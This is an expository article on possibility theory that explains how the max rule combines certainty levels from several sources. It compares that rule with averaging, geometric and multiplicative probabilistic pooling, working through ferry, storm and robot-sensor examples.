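# The max rule of possibility theory for combining certainty levels from several sources, compared with probabilistic pooling

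## Degrees of possibility and degrees of certainty

Possibility theory is a mathematical theory of partial belief. Like probability theory, it grades claims on a scale from 0 to 1, but it gives each claim two linked grades instead of one. The degree of possibility measures how compatible the claim is with the available information. The degree of certainty measures how strongly that information rules out the claim's negation. Researchers in artificial intelligence use the theory to reason from incomplete information and to combine reports from several sources.

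Suppose that two sources report on whether a ferry sailed last night. The first is certain to degree 0.8 that it did, and the second to degree 0.6. For someone who has heard both and knows nothing else, the standard rule in possibility theory, the max rule, gives a certainty of 0.8, the level of the more confident source. Probabilists either average such reports or treat them as evidence and update on them, and their results generally differ from the possibilistic one. A certainty of 0.8 is not a probability of 0.8, so any comparison has to begin with what degrees of certainty mean.

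### Distributions, possibility and certainty

The theory starts from a set of states, which are mutually exclusive descriptions of how things might be, one of which is true. The ferry example needs only two states, "sailed" and "did not sail". A possibility distribution π gives each state s a degree π(s) between 0 and 1. A degree of 0 rules the state out, and a degree of 1 means that there is no evidence against it. Dubois and Prade (2025), in *40 Years of Research in Possibilistic Logic*, require at least one state to have degree 1, a condition they call normalisation, because one of the states must be the actual world. Several states may have degree 1, and the degrees need not sum to 1.

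A claim A is true in some states and false in the others. Its possibility degree is the degree of the most possible state in which it is true:

Π(A) = the highest π(s) among the states s in which A is true.

Its certainty level, which the technical literature calls its degree of necessity, is one minus the possibility degree of its negation:

N(A) = 1 − Π(not A).

A claim is therefore certain exactly to the extent that its negation is impossible. Normalisation requires some state to have degree 1. Either A or its negation is true in that state, so at least one of Π(A) and Π(not A) equals 1, and at least one of N(A) and N(not A) equals 0. This means a single distribution cannot assign positive certainty to both a claim and its negation, and a claim must be fully possible to be even slightly certain.

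Possibility theory needs to convert the two ferry reports, which are certainty levels, into possibility distributions. If a source is certain of A to degree α, then N(A) ≥ α, so no state in which A is false may have a possibility above 1 − α. Many distributions satisfy this constraint. With the states ordered (sailed, did not sail), the first source's 0.8 allows (1, 0.2), (1, 0.1) and (1, 0), among others. The usual choice is the largest distribution. Dubois and Prade (2015), in *Practical Methods for Constructing Possibility Distributions*, derive this choice from a principle of minimal specificity, which keeps every state as possible as the information allows. Choosing (1, 0) would treat the first source as completely certain, although it reported only 0.8. The largest distribution assigns 1 to the states in which A is true and 1 − α to the rest, which gives (1, 0.2) for the first source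 and (1, 0.4) for the second.

| | Possibility: sailed | Possibility: did not sail | Certainty: sailed | Certainty: did not sail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First source | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Second source | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| No information | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

### Ignorance is not one half

No single probability function can represent the bottom row of the table, where someone who has heard nothing about the ferry finds both states fully possible and is not at all certain of either. The probabilities of a claim and its negation must sum to 1, so lowering the probability of "sailed" raises that of "did not sail" by the same amount. Someone with no information who must name a probability will probably choose one half, by symmetry.

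One half is also the right probability for someone who knows that the operator tosses a fair coin each evening to decide whether to sail. As Dubois, Prade and Smets (2001) point out in *New Semantics for Quantitative Possibility Theory*, one cannot tell from even betting rates alone whether they come from complete ignorance or from knowledge that the outcome is random and uniformly distributed. The figure of one half also depends on how one divides up the states. If "did not sail" is split into "stayed in port because of the weather" and "stayed in port because of engine trouble", spreading probability evenly over the three states lowers the probability of "sailed" from one half to one third, although nobody has learned anything. Under the possibility distribution (1, 1, 1), the claim that the ferry sailed still has possibility 1 and certainty 0.

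### The laws for "or" and "and"

Two laws govern compound claims. The possibility of a disjunction is the higher of the two possibilities, and the certainty of a conjunction is the lower of the two certainties:

Π(A or B) = max(Π(A), Π(B))

N(A and B) = min(N(A), N(B)).

The law for "or" follows from the definition of Π, because the most possible state in which "A or B" is true is the more possible of two states: the most possible one in which A is true and the most possible one in which B is true. The law for "and" follows from it by negation. "A and B" is false when A is false or B is false, so the possibility that it is false is the higher of Π(not A) and Π(not B). Subtracting this possibility from 1 gives the certainty of "A and B", which is therefore the lower of the certainties of A and B.

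Describing the ferry with three states illustrates both. The states "sailed on time", "sailed late" and "did not sail" have possibilities 1, 0.7 and 0.2. The claim that the ferry was late or did not sail has possibility 0.7, the higher of 0.7 and 0.2, whereas a probabilist would add the two states' probabilities. "Sailed on time" therefore has certainty 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. The law for "and" gives the same figure, because "sailed" has certainty 0.8, "was not late" has certainty 0.3, and the lower of these is 0.3.

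The main formal difference between the theories is that possibility theory takes maxima where probability theory takes sums. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025), a review of the theory's use in statistics, states that "optimization is to possibility theory what integration is to probability theory". One motivation for taking maxima comes from very rare events. If two mutually exclusive events have probabilities of one in a thousand and one in ten million, the probability that either occurs is 0.0010001, which has the same order of magnitude as the larger probability. Dubois and Prade's 2015 survey traces this order-of-magnitude interpretation to the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, whose ranking theory grades disbelief in this way.

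A conjunction of ten claims that are each certain to degree 0.8 is also certain to degree 0.8, whereas ten independent claims with a probability of 0.8 each have a joint probability of about 0.11.

The certainty of a disjunction, N(A or B), is at least as high as the higher of N(A) and N(B), but it can be much higher. For example, the person with no information is certain to degree 1 that the ferry either sailed or did not, but certain to degree 0 of each alternative.

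### Origins

The economist G. L. S. Shackle built the first version of the theory in *Expectation in Economics* (1949). The book rejected the use of probabilities as decision weights, as Earl and Littleboy (2014) recount in *Potential Surprise and Choice*. Shackle graded a hypothesis by its potential surprise. In the modern notation that Spohn (2017) uses in *Knightian Uncertainty Meets Ranking Theory*, the potential surprise of A is 1 − Π(A), and the certainty of A is the potential surprise of its negation. The engineer Lotfi Zadeh independently derived graded possibility from the theory of fuzzy sets, which allows partial membership. In an example from *Fuzzy Sets as a Basis for a Theory of Possibility* (Zadeh, 1978), the statement "John is young" makes it possible to degree 0.7 that John is 28, because 28 fits the word "young" to about that degree. The computer scientists Didier Dubois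 and Henri Prade then developed the paired measures of possibility and necessity into a general theory of uncertain belief, which they set out in a 1988 book, and built a logic of certainty levels on it.

### What the numbers mean

Shackle's and Zadeh's degrees measure somewhat different things. Zadeh's best-known example concerns the number of eggs Hans eats for breakfast. Eating three eggs has possibility 1, because Hans could easily do it, and probability 0.1, because he seldom does. Dubois and Prade (2011), in *Possibility Theory and its Applications*, observe that this kind of ease is feasibility, whereas Shackle's degrees describe a state of knowledge. The degrees in the ferry reports are of Shackle's kind. Spohn objects more broadly that possibility theory has no clear account of measurement, because it leaves open which magnitude the degrees measure. There are two main replies to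 this objection.

On the ordinal reading, only the ranking of the degrees matters, so words could replace the numbers. Lang, Dubois and Prade (1991), in *A Logic of Graded Possibility and Certainty Coping with Partial Inconsistency*, write 0.3 for "weakly certain", 0.6 for "moderately certain", 0.8 for "rather certain" and 0.9 for "almost certain", and they describe the approach as "ordering rather than counting". Any transformation that preserves the order and leaves 0 and 1 unchanged therefore preserves all the information. For example, squaring the possibilities turns (1, 0.2) and (1, 0.4) into (1, 0.04) and (1, 0.16). The certainties rise from 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.96 and 0.84, but the first source is still more certain than the second.

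An order-preserving change of labels, such as squaring every degree, does not affect which degree is the maximum or minimum, but it can change how an average compares with other degrees. For example, the average of 0.2 and 0.4 is 0.3, which is below a third degree of 0.31. After squaring, the average is 0.10 and the third degree is 0.0961, so the order is reversed. Averaging degrees therefore has no meaning on the ordinal reading, and neither does multiplying them. The ordinal reading requires little from each source, but it assumes that all sources use the same scale. If one person's "rather certain" amounts to another's "moderately certain", comparing their levels is a mistake.

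On the numerical reading, the certainty level of a claim is a lower bound on its probability and the possibility degree is an upper bound, so N(A) ≤ P(A) ≤ Π(A). A possibility distribution then represents a credal set, which is the set of all probability functions that respect given lower and upper bounds, here N and Π. For the first source, this set contains every function that gives "sailed" a probability between 0.8 and 1; for the second, every function that gives it a probability between 0.6 and 1; and for the person with no information, every probability function. Each bound is tight, meaning that some function in the set reaches it.

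In *A Geometric and Game-Theoretic Study of the Conjunction of Possibility Measures*, Miranda, Troffaes and Destercke (2014) interpret the upper bound as the lowest price at which a person would sell a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true. Someone who adopts the second source's distribution would sell a ticket on "did not sail" for 0.4 or more or, equivalently, pay up to 0.6 for a ticket on "sailed".

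Dubois, Prade and Smets derive certainty levels from bets in a different way. They start from ordinary betting rates, note that many states of belief could produce the same rates, and select the one that commits the bettor to the least. They prove that this state of belief always takes the form of a possibility distribution. When there are only two possibilities, a betting rate p of at least one half on "sailed" corresponds to a certainty of 2p − 1. The first source's certainty of 0.8 therefore corresponds to a betting rate of 0.9, the second source's 0.6 to a rate of 0.8, and a certainty of 0 to an even bet. This difference matters when certainty levels are put into a formula made for probabilities.

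The numerical reading also limits which probability intervals can be expressed. A claim always has either certainty 0 or possibility 1, so the interval for its probability always starts at 0 or ends at 1. No possibility distribution can express "between 0.4 and 0.7", or the probability of exactly one half for the operator's coin. The theory can represent ignorance, but distinguishing ignorance from a known even chance requires credal sets, which are more general.

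*Is Imprecise Credence Rational?* (2008), a weblog post, reports an argument by the philosopher Roger White that ignorance does warrant a credence of one half. In the ferry example, a friend who knows whether the ferry sailed labels the two sides of a fair coin "sailed" and "did not sail", puts the true label on the heads side, and hides which side is heads. The coin lands with "sailed" showing. The ferry therefore sailed if and only if the coin landed heads, so the two claims must have the same credence. But the result seems to give no evidence about either claim, and heads had a credence of one half, so the credence in "sailed" must have been one half from the start. Anyone who represents ignorance by the interval from 0 to 1 has to reject a step, typically by accepting that seeing the label spreads the credence in heads over the whole interval too. That is awkward for a fair coin, though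 perhaps no worse than a probability that changes when "did not sail" is split in two. The argument does not apply to the ordinal reading, which assigns no probability to heads.

Under the numerical reading, the law for "and" also makes a strong assumption about how the failures of two claims overlap. If we know only that A and B each have a probability of at least 0.8, their conjunction is only sure to have a probability of at least 0.6, because A might fail in one fifth of the cases and B in a different fifth. Possibility theory gives the conjunction 0.8, because the states with a possibility above 0.2 make both claims true, and every function in the credal set gives those states a total probability of at least 0.8. *Efficiency of Valid Inferential Models* (2026) states the general condition that a probability function belongs to the credal set exactly when, for every level α, it gives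 the states with a possibility above α a total probability of at least 1 − α. The failures of A and B therefore lie within the same fifth of the cases. Spohn recalls that Glenn Shafer, whose theory of belief functions includes possibility theory as a special case, called evidence of this kind consonant, meaning that all of it points in one direction.

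## How combining sources leads to the highest certainty level

In possibility theory, the max rule follows from treating each report as a constraint on possibility distributions and assuming no more than the constraints require, so it is not an axiom of the theory. On a yes/no question, the resulting certainty level is the highest one reported. When the sources also report on connected claims, the result can be higher than any level they reported.

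### From constraints to the max rule

In the ferry example, the first report limits the possibility of "did not sail" to 0.2, and the second limits it to 0.4. Someone who accepts both reports needs a distribution within both limits. Any distribution within the first limit is also within the second, so the second report changes nothing.

This depends on reading the levels as lower bounds, so that the second source's 0.6 allows someone with better information to be more certain. If it meant exactly 0.6 given everything anyone knows, it would contradict the first source's level, and no distribution could satisfy both.

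Many distributions still meet both constraints. The principle of minimum specificity, which selected the largest distribution for a single report, also works for several. One distribution is less specific than another if it gives every state at least as high a degree. *The Possibilistic Horn Non-Clausal Knowledge Bases* (2021) notes that a set of lower bounds on certainty always has exactly one least specific distribution. To construct it, suppose that report i says that claim Aᵢ is certain at least to degree αᵢ:

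1. Each report puts a ceiling of 1 − αᵢ on every state in which Aᵢ is false, and no ceiling on the other states.
2. A state may have several ceilings, and its possibility has to stay at or below the lowest of them.
3. Give each state exactly its lowest ceiling, or 1 if it has none.

The result meets every constraint, and any other distribution that does so gives each state an equal or lower possibility. Dubois, Lang and Prade prove this in the handbook chapter *Possibilistic logic*. The same distribution results from converting each report separately and then applying the min rule, which keeps the lowest possibility that any source gives each state. For the ferry, the rule combines (1, 0.2) and (1, 0.4) into (1, 0.2), which gives "sailed" a certainty of 0.8.

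For any number of sources that support the same answer to a yes/no question, the calculation is

N(A) = 1 − min(1 − α₁, …, 1 − αₙ) = max(α₁, …, αₙ),

which is the max rule. If the sources support opposite answers, both states have ceilings below 1 and no normalised distribution meets all the constraints. The inconsistency degree measures the size of this clash.

Minimum specificity is a cautious principle, which *Possibility and Necessity Functions over Non-classical Logics* (2013) describes as choosing the smallest certainty levels that satisfy all the constraints. Every distribution that fits the two ferry reports makes "sailed" certain at least to degree 0.8, so the principle selects 0.8. Agreement between the sources doesn't raise this level, because the reports are compatible with a certainty of 0.95 but do not imply it. Benferhat and Sossai (2013), in *Merging uncertain knowledge bases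 in a possibilistic logic framework*, remark that when two experts independently consider a state rather impossible, it may be reasonable to consider it less possible than either of them does, a result the min rule cannot produce.

The principle also works only for reports that lower possibilities. Suppose a third source says the possibility that the ferry did not sail is at least 0.5. This report sets a floor instead of a ceiling, and the largest distribution consistent with it is (1, 1), which means total ignorance. Combining (1, 1) with the other two distributions still gives (1, 0.2), even though 0.2 is below the floor. A source that only expresses doubt therefore does not affect the result. *Bipolar Possibilistic Representations* (2013) treats floors as a separate kind of information and applies the opposite principle to them, giving each state the smallest degree that the floors permit.

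### When the result exceeds every report

With more than two states, the combined certainty of A can be higher than the highest level reported by any source, but not lower. In every state where A is false, the combined possibility is no higher than the possibility any single source gives that state. The highest possibility among these states, Π(not A), is therefore no higher after combination than it was for any source. Since N(A) = 1 − Π(not A), the combined certainty of A is at least as high as each source's certainty of A.

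If A is false in only one state, the combined certainty of A equals the highest certainty from any single source, because the source that gives that state the lowest possibility is also the one most certain of A. If A is false in several states, different sources may treat different ones as possible.

*A principled analysis of merging operations in possibilistic logic* (Benferhat, Dubois and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two claims, ψ and φ. Let ψ be "the storm passed" and φ be "the ferry sailed". One source is certain of ψ to degree 0.9. The other is certain to degree 0.8 that ψ implies φ, which is false only if the storm passed and the ferry did not sail. Each source is certain of φ only to degree 0.2.

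| State | First source | Second source | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm passed, ferry sailed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Storm passed, ferry did not sail | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Storm continued, ferry sailed | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Storm continued, ferry did not sail | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The ferry did not sail in the second and fourth states. The first source gives the second state a possibility of 0.8, and the second source gives the fourth state a possibility of 0.8, so each source is certain of φ only to degree 0.2. But each source gives a low possibility to the state that the other rates at 0.8. After combination, the two states have possibilities of 0.2 and 0.1, so φ is certain to degree 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

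In their own calculation, Benferhat and colleagues average the two distributions instead. The averages for the two states are 0.5 and 0.45, so even averaging raises the certainty of φ from 0.2 to 0.5. They also prove that, under any idempotent rule, the certainty of φ can exceed the highest level that any source gives it only if the claims the sources hold above that level jointly imply φ. A rule is idempotent if combining a report with itself returns the same report, as the min rule and the average do. In the example, the claims above 0.2 are "the storm passed" and "if the storm passed, the ferry sailed", which together imply φ. If the second source's conditional had been about trains, the certainty that the ferry sailed would have stayed at 0.2.

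The inference to 0.8 relies on two premises, and no single source is confident of both. Whether that is acceptable depends on the purpose. Dubois, Lang and Prade, in *Dealing with multi-source information in possibilistic logic*, describe an alternative that labels every claim with each source's certainty of it and calculates the certainty of conclusions separately for each source. When two premises come from different sources, neither source is certain of both, so the conclusion gets no support from either. In the storm example, φ would stay at 0.2 for both sources. Such labels are useful for finding out what each source supports, but a person who trusts all the reports has no reason to keep the premises apart.

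### Why taking the maximum claim by claim fails

Applying the max rule directly to every claim, by keeping the highest certainty that any source gives it, can produce levels that no possibility distribution could have. Suppose that one source supports A with certainty 0.8 and has no information about B, while another supports B with certainty 0.7 and has no information about A. Each source then gives "A and B" a certainty of 0, so taking the maximum claim by claim gives 0.8 for A, 0.7 for B and 0 for "A and B". But under the law for "and", the certainty of "A and B" must be the lower of the certainties of A and B, which is 0.7.

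Applying the min rule to the distributions gives the right figure. The state in which both claims are true keeps a possibility of 1. The state in which only B is false gets 0.3, and the two states in which A is false get 0.2. The highest possibility among the states that make "A and B" false is 0.3, so the certainty of "A and B" is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

In the paper on multi-source information, Dubois and colleagues consider every function that calculates a claim's combined certainty from the sources' levels for that claim alone. They require the function to return the common level when all sources agree, and to produce levels that obey the law for "and". Only functions that take the minimum of the sources' levels, possibly after adjusting each source's levels, meet both requirements. Without adjustments, this minimum is the level of the least certain source. The result rules out the max rule and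 any other claim-by-claim formula that doesn't take such a minimum.

The paper compares this with ordinary logic. If one person believes everything that follows from A and another believes everything that follows from B, the beliefs they share form a logically complete set, because anything that follows from shared beliefs is also shared. Their pooled beliefs do not form such a set, because the pool contains A and B separately but lacks "A and B" until someone draws the inference. Taking the maximum is therefore legitimate for the claims the sources actually state, as long as one then works out what those claims jointly imply.

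If certainty levels are read numerically, as lower bounds on probability, the figure of 0.7 for "A and B" can be too high. Suppose the probability is 0.5 that A and B are both true, 0.3 that only A is true and 0.2 that only B is true. Then A has a probability of 0.8 and B has a probability of 0.7, which fits both sources' reports, but "A and B" has a probability of only 0.5. The min rule excludes this case because every possibility distribution involves the assumption that the failures of different claims overlap. That assumption may be plausible for a single body of consonant evidence, but the min rule also applies it to claims from different sources, and there are no grounds for it when the sources' errors have unrelated causes. The ordinal reading avoids this problem because it assigns no probabilities, but its 0.7 therefore doesn't indicate how often both claims are true.

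### Weakest premise, strongest proof

Working with distributions becomes impractical when there are many claims, since ten yes/no claims already produce 1,024 states. Possibilistic logic obtains the same certainty levels from a base, which is a list of claims with a lower bound on the certainty of each. Under the min rule, merging two sources means merging their lists, as Dubois and Prade explain in their 2025 survey. If a claim appears on both lists, the entry with the lower level is redundant.

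A conclusion usually needs several premises. If p is certain at least to degree α and "p implies q" at least to degree β, the law for "and" makes their conjunction certain at least to degree min(α, β). Since q is true whenever the conjunction is true, q is certain at least to that degree too. The conclusion of a proof is therefore at least as certain as its weakest premise. Dubois and Prade trace this idea to Theophrastus, Aristotle's successor. In *Theorem Proving Under Uncertainty*, Dubois, Lang and Prade call it a simple result that agrees with intuition.

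A conclusion may have several proofs, and each proof sets a lower bound on the conclusion's certainty. All the bounds hold at once, so the conclusion's certainty level is the highest of them. Lang and colleagues give each proof the lowest level among its premises, and each conclusion the highest level among its proofs. In the ferry example, each report is a one-line proof that the ferry sailed, and the stronger proof gives 0.8. In the storm example, the direct proofs of φ give 0.2, but the proof that combines the two sources gives min(0.9, 0.8) = 0.8.

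Benferhat and Sossai apply the procedure to a mobile robot that needs to know whether it is in the north-west corner of a room. Its sonar provides uncertain facts about nearby walls and about occlusions, which are obstructions in a given direction:

| Fact from the sonar | Certainty |
|---|---|
| There is a wall to the west | 0.4 |
| There is an occlusion to the north | 0.5 |
| There is an occlusion to the west | 0.8 |
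| The robot is close to the west wall | 0.7 |
| The robot is close to the north wall | 0.4 |

Two rules lead from these facts to the claim that the sonar has detected a corner. Under the first, occlusions to the north and west indicate a corner with certainty 0.5, so this proof has level min(0.5, 0.5, 0.8) = 0.5. Under the second, a wall to the west and an occlusion to the north indicate a corner with certainty 0.8, but the fact about the wall is weak, so this proof has level min(0.8, 0.4, 0.5) = 0.4, lower than the first even though its rule is more certain. By a further rule, with certainty 1, the robot is in the corner if it has detected a corner and is close to both walls. The sonar therefore supports the final conclusion to degree min(1, 0.5, 0.7, 0.4) = 0.4.

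The robot's camera separately supports the same conclusion. Its information about the robot's location is certain to degree 0.6, and the rule linking that location to the corner is fully certain. The combined certainty is that of the stronger proof, 0.6, so the sonar's evidence adds nothing. Because the two sensors are independent, Benferhat and Sossai recommend a rule with reinforcement here. The product rule, for example, gives 0.76.

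The result can also be found with ordinary logic alone, by discarding every premise below some level and checking whether the rest imply the conclusion. The conclusion's certainty is the highest level at which they still do. In the robot example, the premises at 0.6 or above imply the conclusion, but any higher cut-off removes the camera's fact, and the conclusion no longer follows. Benferhat and Sossai note that inference in possibilistic logic is about as computationally hard as inference in classical logic. The procedure is also complete, meaning it always finds the full certainty that the combined distribution gives a conclusion.

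Probabilistic inference from one pair of premises at a time lacks this completeness. If two premises have probabilities of at least α and β, a conclusion drawn from them is only sure to have a probability of at least max(0, α + β − 1), which is 0.7 instead of 0.8 in the storm example. *Automated reasoning using possibilistic logic* (Dubois, Lang and Prade, 2013) shows that chaining such steps can miss part of what the premises guarantee. In its example, "r implies q" has a probability of at least 0.7, r at least 0.6 and "not q" at least 0.5. The stepwise method gives a lower bound of 0.6 for "q implies r", but the premises together guarantee 0.8. Since "r and not q" has a probability of at most 0.3, "r and q" has a probability of at least 0.3. "q implies r" is true if either "r and q" or "not q" is true, and these cannot both be true, so its probability is at least 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8.

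Possibilistic proofs are simpler because their certainty level doesn't depend on how many weak premises they contain. A proof with one premise at 0.8 and two fully certain premises has the same level as a proof with three premises at 0.8. Dubois and Prade describe a refinement that keeps the whole list of levels and compares lists starting from the weakest entry. Both lists here start with 0.8, but the first proof ranks higher because its second entry is 1 rather than 0.8. The refinement doesn't change the certainty level of either proof, which remains 0.8.

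### Two different maxima

The "max rule" is named for what it does to certainty levels, whereas much of the technical literature names rules for what they do to possibility degrees. A statement's certainty is 1 minus the possibility of its negation, so the max rule for certainty is the min rule for possibility distributions. Taking the maximum of the possibility degrees is a different operation, called the disjunctive rule. In the ferry example, the disjunctive rule combines (1, 0.2) and (1, 0.4) into (1, 0.4), which gives "sailed" a certainty of 0.6, the level of the less confident source.

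| Possibility kept for each state | Certainty of a yes/no claim | Ferry | Merged list of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest (min rule) | Highest reported level | 0.8 | All claims from both lists |
| Highest (disjunctive rule) | Lowest reported level | 0.6 | Only "or" claims that pair one entry from each list |

The terms "union" and "intersection" can also be confusing here. Merging two lists of claims is a union, but the sets of acceptable states intersect because a state has to be compatible with every claim on the merged list. The disjunctive rule instead takes the union of these sets, so it accepts any state that either source accepts. If one source is certain of A to degree 0.8 and the other is certain of B to degree 0.7, the disjunctive rule keeps only "A or B", with a certainty of 0.7.

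### What the rule requires

The derivation treats each report as a constraint that a correct combined distribution must meet, which is appropriate only if every source is reliable. Benferhat and Sossai restrict the min rule to sources that are all fully reliable, and reserve the disjunctive rule for cases where at least one source is reliable but nobody knows which. *Valid and efficient possibilistic fusion* (2026), which is about combining statistical results, makes the same distinction. A source can be reliable in this sense and still be certain only to degree 0.8, provided that its evidence justifies that degree.

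Under the max rule, a source's error affects the result only if it changes the highest reported level. If the second ferry source reports 0.75 instead of 0.6, the result is still 0.8. If the first source reports 0.8 when it should have reported 0.5, the result is 0.8 when it should have been 0.6, the second source's level. Adding careful sources that report lower levels does not correct an overstatement by the most confident source.

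The sources also need a shared scale. Benferhat, Lagrue and Rossit (2009) observe in *An Analysis of Sum-Based Incommensurable Belief Base Merging* that most merging methods assume the sources have one, and that this assumption may be too strong for information from web sources of unknown quality.

Some conclusions hold even without a shared scale. Benferhat, Lagrue and Rossit consider every way of reassigning the levels that preserves each source's own ordering, and accept only what holds under all of them. For a method that adds up the sources' degrees of disbelief, they prove that under this rule one state ranks above another exactly when no source ranks it lower and at least one ranks it higher. Both ferry sources rank "sailed" above "did not sail", so that ranking holds without a shared scale, though the figure of 0.8 does not. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Merging Lightweight Ontologies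 in Possibility Theory* (Benferhat, Bouraoui and colleagues, 2017) also drops the assumption of a shared scale, which an earlier method for merging such ontologies had needed.

If the sources do share a scale, the ordinal reading is enough, because the derivation uses only minima, maxima and the order-reversing step from α to 1 − α. Relying on order alone also rules out most alternatives to the max rule. *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale* (Marichal and Mesiar, 2009) surveys the ways of combining values that remain valid under every order-preserving change of labels. If a higher input may never lower the result and all sources count equally, the only such functions, apart from constants, return the value at a fixed rank, such as the lowest, the median or the highest. With two sources, that leaves the lowest and the highest, which are 0.6 and 0.8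 for the ferry. The assumption that both sources are reliable selects 0.8.

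## What averaging and Bayesian updating do with the same reports

To average the two ferry reports or use them in Bayesian updating, we first have to decide what probabilities they express. The simplest assumption is that the first source gives "sailed" a probability of 0.8 and the second gives it 0.6. This changes the content of the reports, because the second source would then also give "did not sail" a probability of 0.4.

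### Three formulas and their results

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, compare three ways of merging several probability functions into one. Linear pooling takes a weighted arithmetic average. If the sources have probability functions P₁, …, Pₙ, and their weights w₁, …, wₙ are non-negative and sum to 1, the pooled probability of a claim A is

P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A).

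With equal weights, the ferry reports give (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.70.

Geometric pooling starts from the states instead of the claims. It takes a weighted geometric average of the probabilities that the sources give each state s, and then rescales the results:

P(s) = c · P₁(s)^w₁ · … · Pₙ(s)^wₙ,

where the constant c makes the probabilities of all states sum to 1. For "sailed", the square root of 0.8 × 0.6 is 0.693. For "did not sail", the square root of 0.2 × 0.4 is 0.283. Dividing 0.693 by the sum of the two gives 0.71.

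Multiplicative pooling multiplies the probabilities without averaging them:

P(s) = c · P₁(s) · … · Pₙ(s).

Multiplying the two sources' probabilities gives 0.48 for "sailed" and 0.08 for its negation, so "sailed" gets 0.48/0.56, or about 0.86. The calculation is easier with odds, the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation. The first source's odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4 and the second's are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Their product is 6, which corresponds to a probability of 6/7. Geometric pooling with equal weights takes the square root of this product, which gives odds of about 2.45.

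The last column of the table replaces the second source with one that has no information about the ferry. Its probability for "sailed" is 0.5, by symmetry, and its certainty level is 0.

| Method | Reports of 0.8 and 0.6 | Report of 0.8 and a source that knows nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pooling | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Geometric pooling | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Max rule | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Multiplicative pooling | 0.86 | 0.80 |

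Certainty levels can also be converted through betting rates, as Dubois and colleagues propose, instead of being equated with probabilities. Certainties of 0.8 and 0.6 then correspond to rates of 0.9 and 0.8. Linear pooling of these rates gives 0.85, geometric pooling 0.86 and multiplicative pooling 0.97, while the max rule's certainty of 0.8 corresponds to a rate of 0.9. The methods rank in the same order as when certainty levels are equated with probabilities. Dubois and colleagues also derive the max rule's figure from the betting rates themselves. They look for the least committed state of belief that is at least as informative as each source's, and they prove that the min rule produces it. Their argument does not need the assumption behind the figure of 0.97, that the sources have separate evidence.

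The max rule does not work for pooling probabilities, because the results can sum to more than 1. Keeping the higher probability for each state here would give "sailed" 0.8 and "did not sail" 0.4, which sum to 1.2. The rule works for the certainty levels here because neither source assigns any certainty to "did not sail".

### Linear pooling and the independence of claims

The main formal argument for averaging begins with two requirements. The pooled probability of a claim should depend only on the sources' probabilities for that claim, and if all sources have the same probability function, the pool should have it too. Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981) proved that linear pooling, or weighted averaging, is the only method that meets both requirements when there are more than two states.

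The reason is that when A and B exclude each other, the pooled probability of "A or B" must be the sum of the pooled probabilities of A and B. If each pooled probability depends only on the probabilities the sources give that claim, then adding two claims' probabilities source by source and pooling the totals must give the same result as pooling each claim separately and adding. The only functions with values between 0 and 1 that do this multiply each source's probability by a fixed weight and add the results. The second requirement then makes the weights sum to 1. A source must therefore have the same weight for every claim, even if it knows far more about the weather than about engines.

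The theorem doesn't settle the ferry case, which has only two states. With two states, the geometric and multiplicative formulas also depend only on the sources' probabilities for "sailed", and geometric pooling also preserves unanimity. The argument for 0.70 over 0.71 therefore relies on wanting the same method for questions with few states and questions with many.

Dietrich and List give two practical reasons for pooling probabilities claim by claim. A committee can divide a large question into small ones and pool its opinions on each separately, and a chair cannot change the pooled probability of snow by adding hail to the list of topics. McConway showed that pooling claim by claim is equivalent to immunity from this kind of manipulation.

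Opinions about other claims can contain evidence about the one in question. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) describes two witnesses to a race between horses A, B and C. If both give each horse a probability of one third, neither has a reason to change. Now suppose that each has strong and independent evidence favouring B over C, so both give A one third, B almost two thirds and C almost nothing. Together they have very good evidence for B. C's probability is already close to zero, so B's can rise much only if A's falls. Multiplicative pooling gives A about 0.2 and B about 0.8. Linear pooling leaves A at one third because both witnesses gave it one third.

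Linear pooling can also create correlations. In an example from Easwaran and colleagues, one person thinks that each of two coins has a one-third chance of landing heads, the other thinks two thirds, and both regard the tosses as independent. In the average of their opinions, the probability that the second coin lands heads is 1/2, but it rises to 5/9 once the first has landed heads. Multiplying the opinions keeps the tosses independent. Dietrich and List doubt that pooling should preserve every shared judgement of independence, since some are accidental. The correlation also makes sense if the average expresses doubt about which person is right, because heads on the first toss then supports the person who gave heads the higher probability.

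Dietrich and List conclude that averaging has a procedural justification but not an epistemic one. It gives every member of a group a fair say in a compromise, but does not in general use the members' information well. There is at least one exception, which is that for frequencies from separate samples, linear pooling with weights proportional to sample size gives the same result as adding up the data. Suppose one harbour log records 80 ferry sailings in 100 evenings, and a second records 60 in 100 other evenings. The combined frequency is 140 in 200, or 0.70, which is the equally weighted average of 0.80 and 0.60. If the first log instead recorded 20 sailings in 25 evenings, the combined frequency would be 80 in 125, or 0.64, which is the average with weights of one fifth and four fifths.

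### Geometric pooling and shared evidence

Suppose that after forming their opinions, both ferry sources learn that the harbour lights were on at departure time. The probability of the lights being on is 0.8 if the ferry sailed and 0.4 if it did not, so this evidence doubles each source's odds that it sailed, from 4 to 8 and from 1.5 to 3. Someone could pool the updated opinions, or pool the original ones and then update the result.

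| Method | Update, then pool | Pool, then update |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pooling | 0.819 | 0.824 |
| Geometric pooling | 0.830 | 0.830 |
| Multiplicative pooling | 0.960 | 0.923 |

Only geometric pooling gives the same answer in both orders, a property statisticians call external Bayesianity. Its weights sum to 1, so a factor of 2 in every source's odds becomes a factor of 2 in the pooled odds. Multiplicative pooling turns it into a factor of 4 if the sources update first, and so counts the lights twice. If a pooling rule lacks this property, as Dietrich and List point out, someone who controls when a group receives information can influence the group's conclusion.

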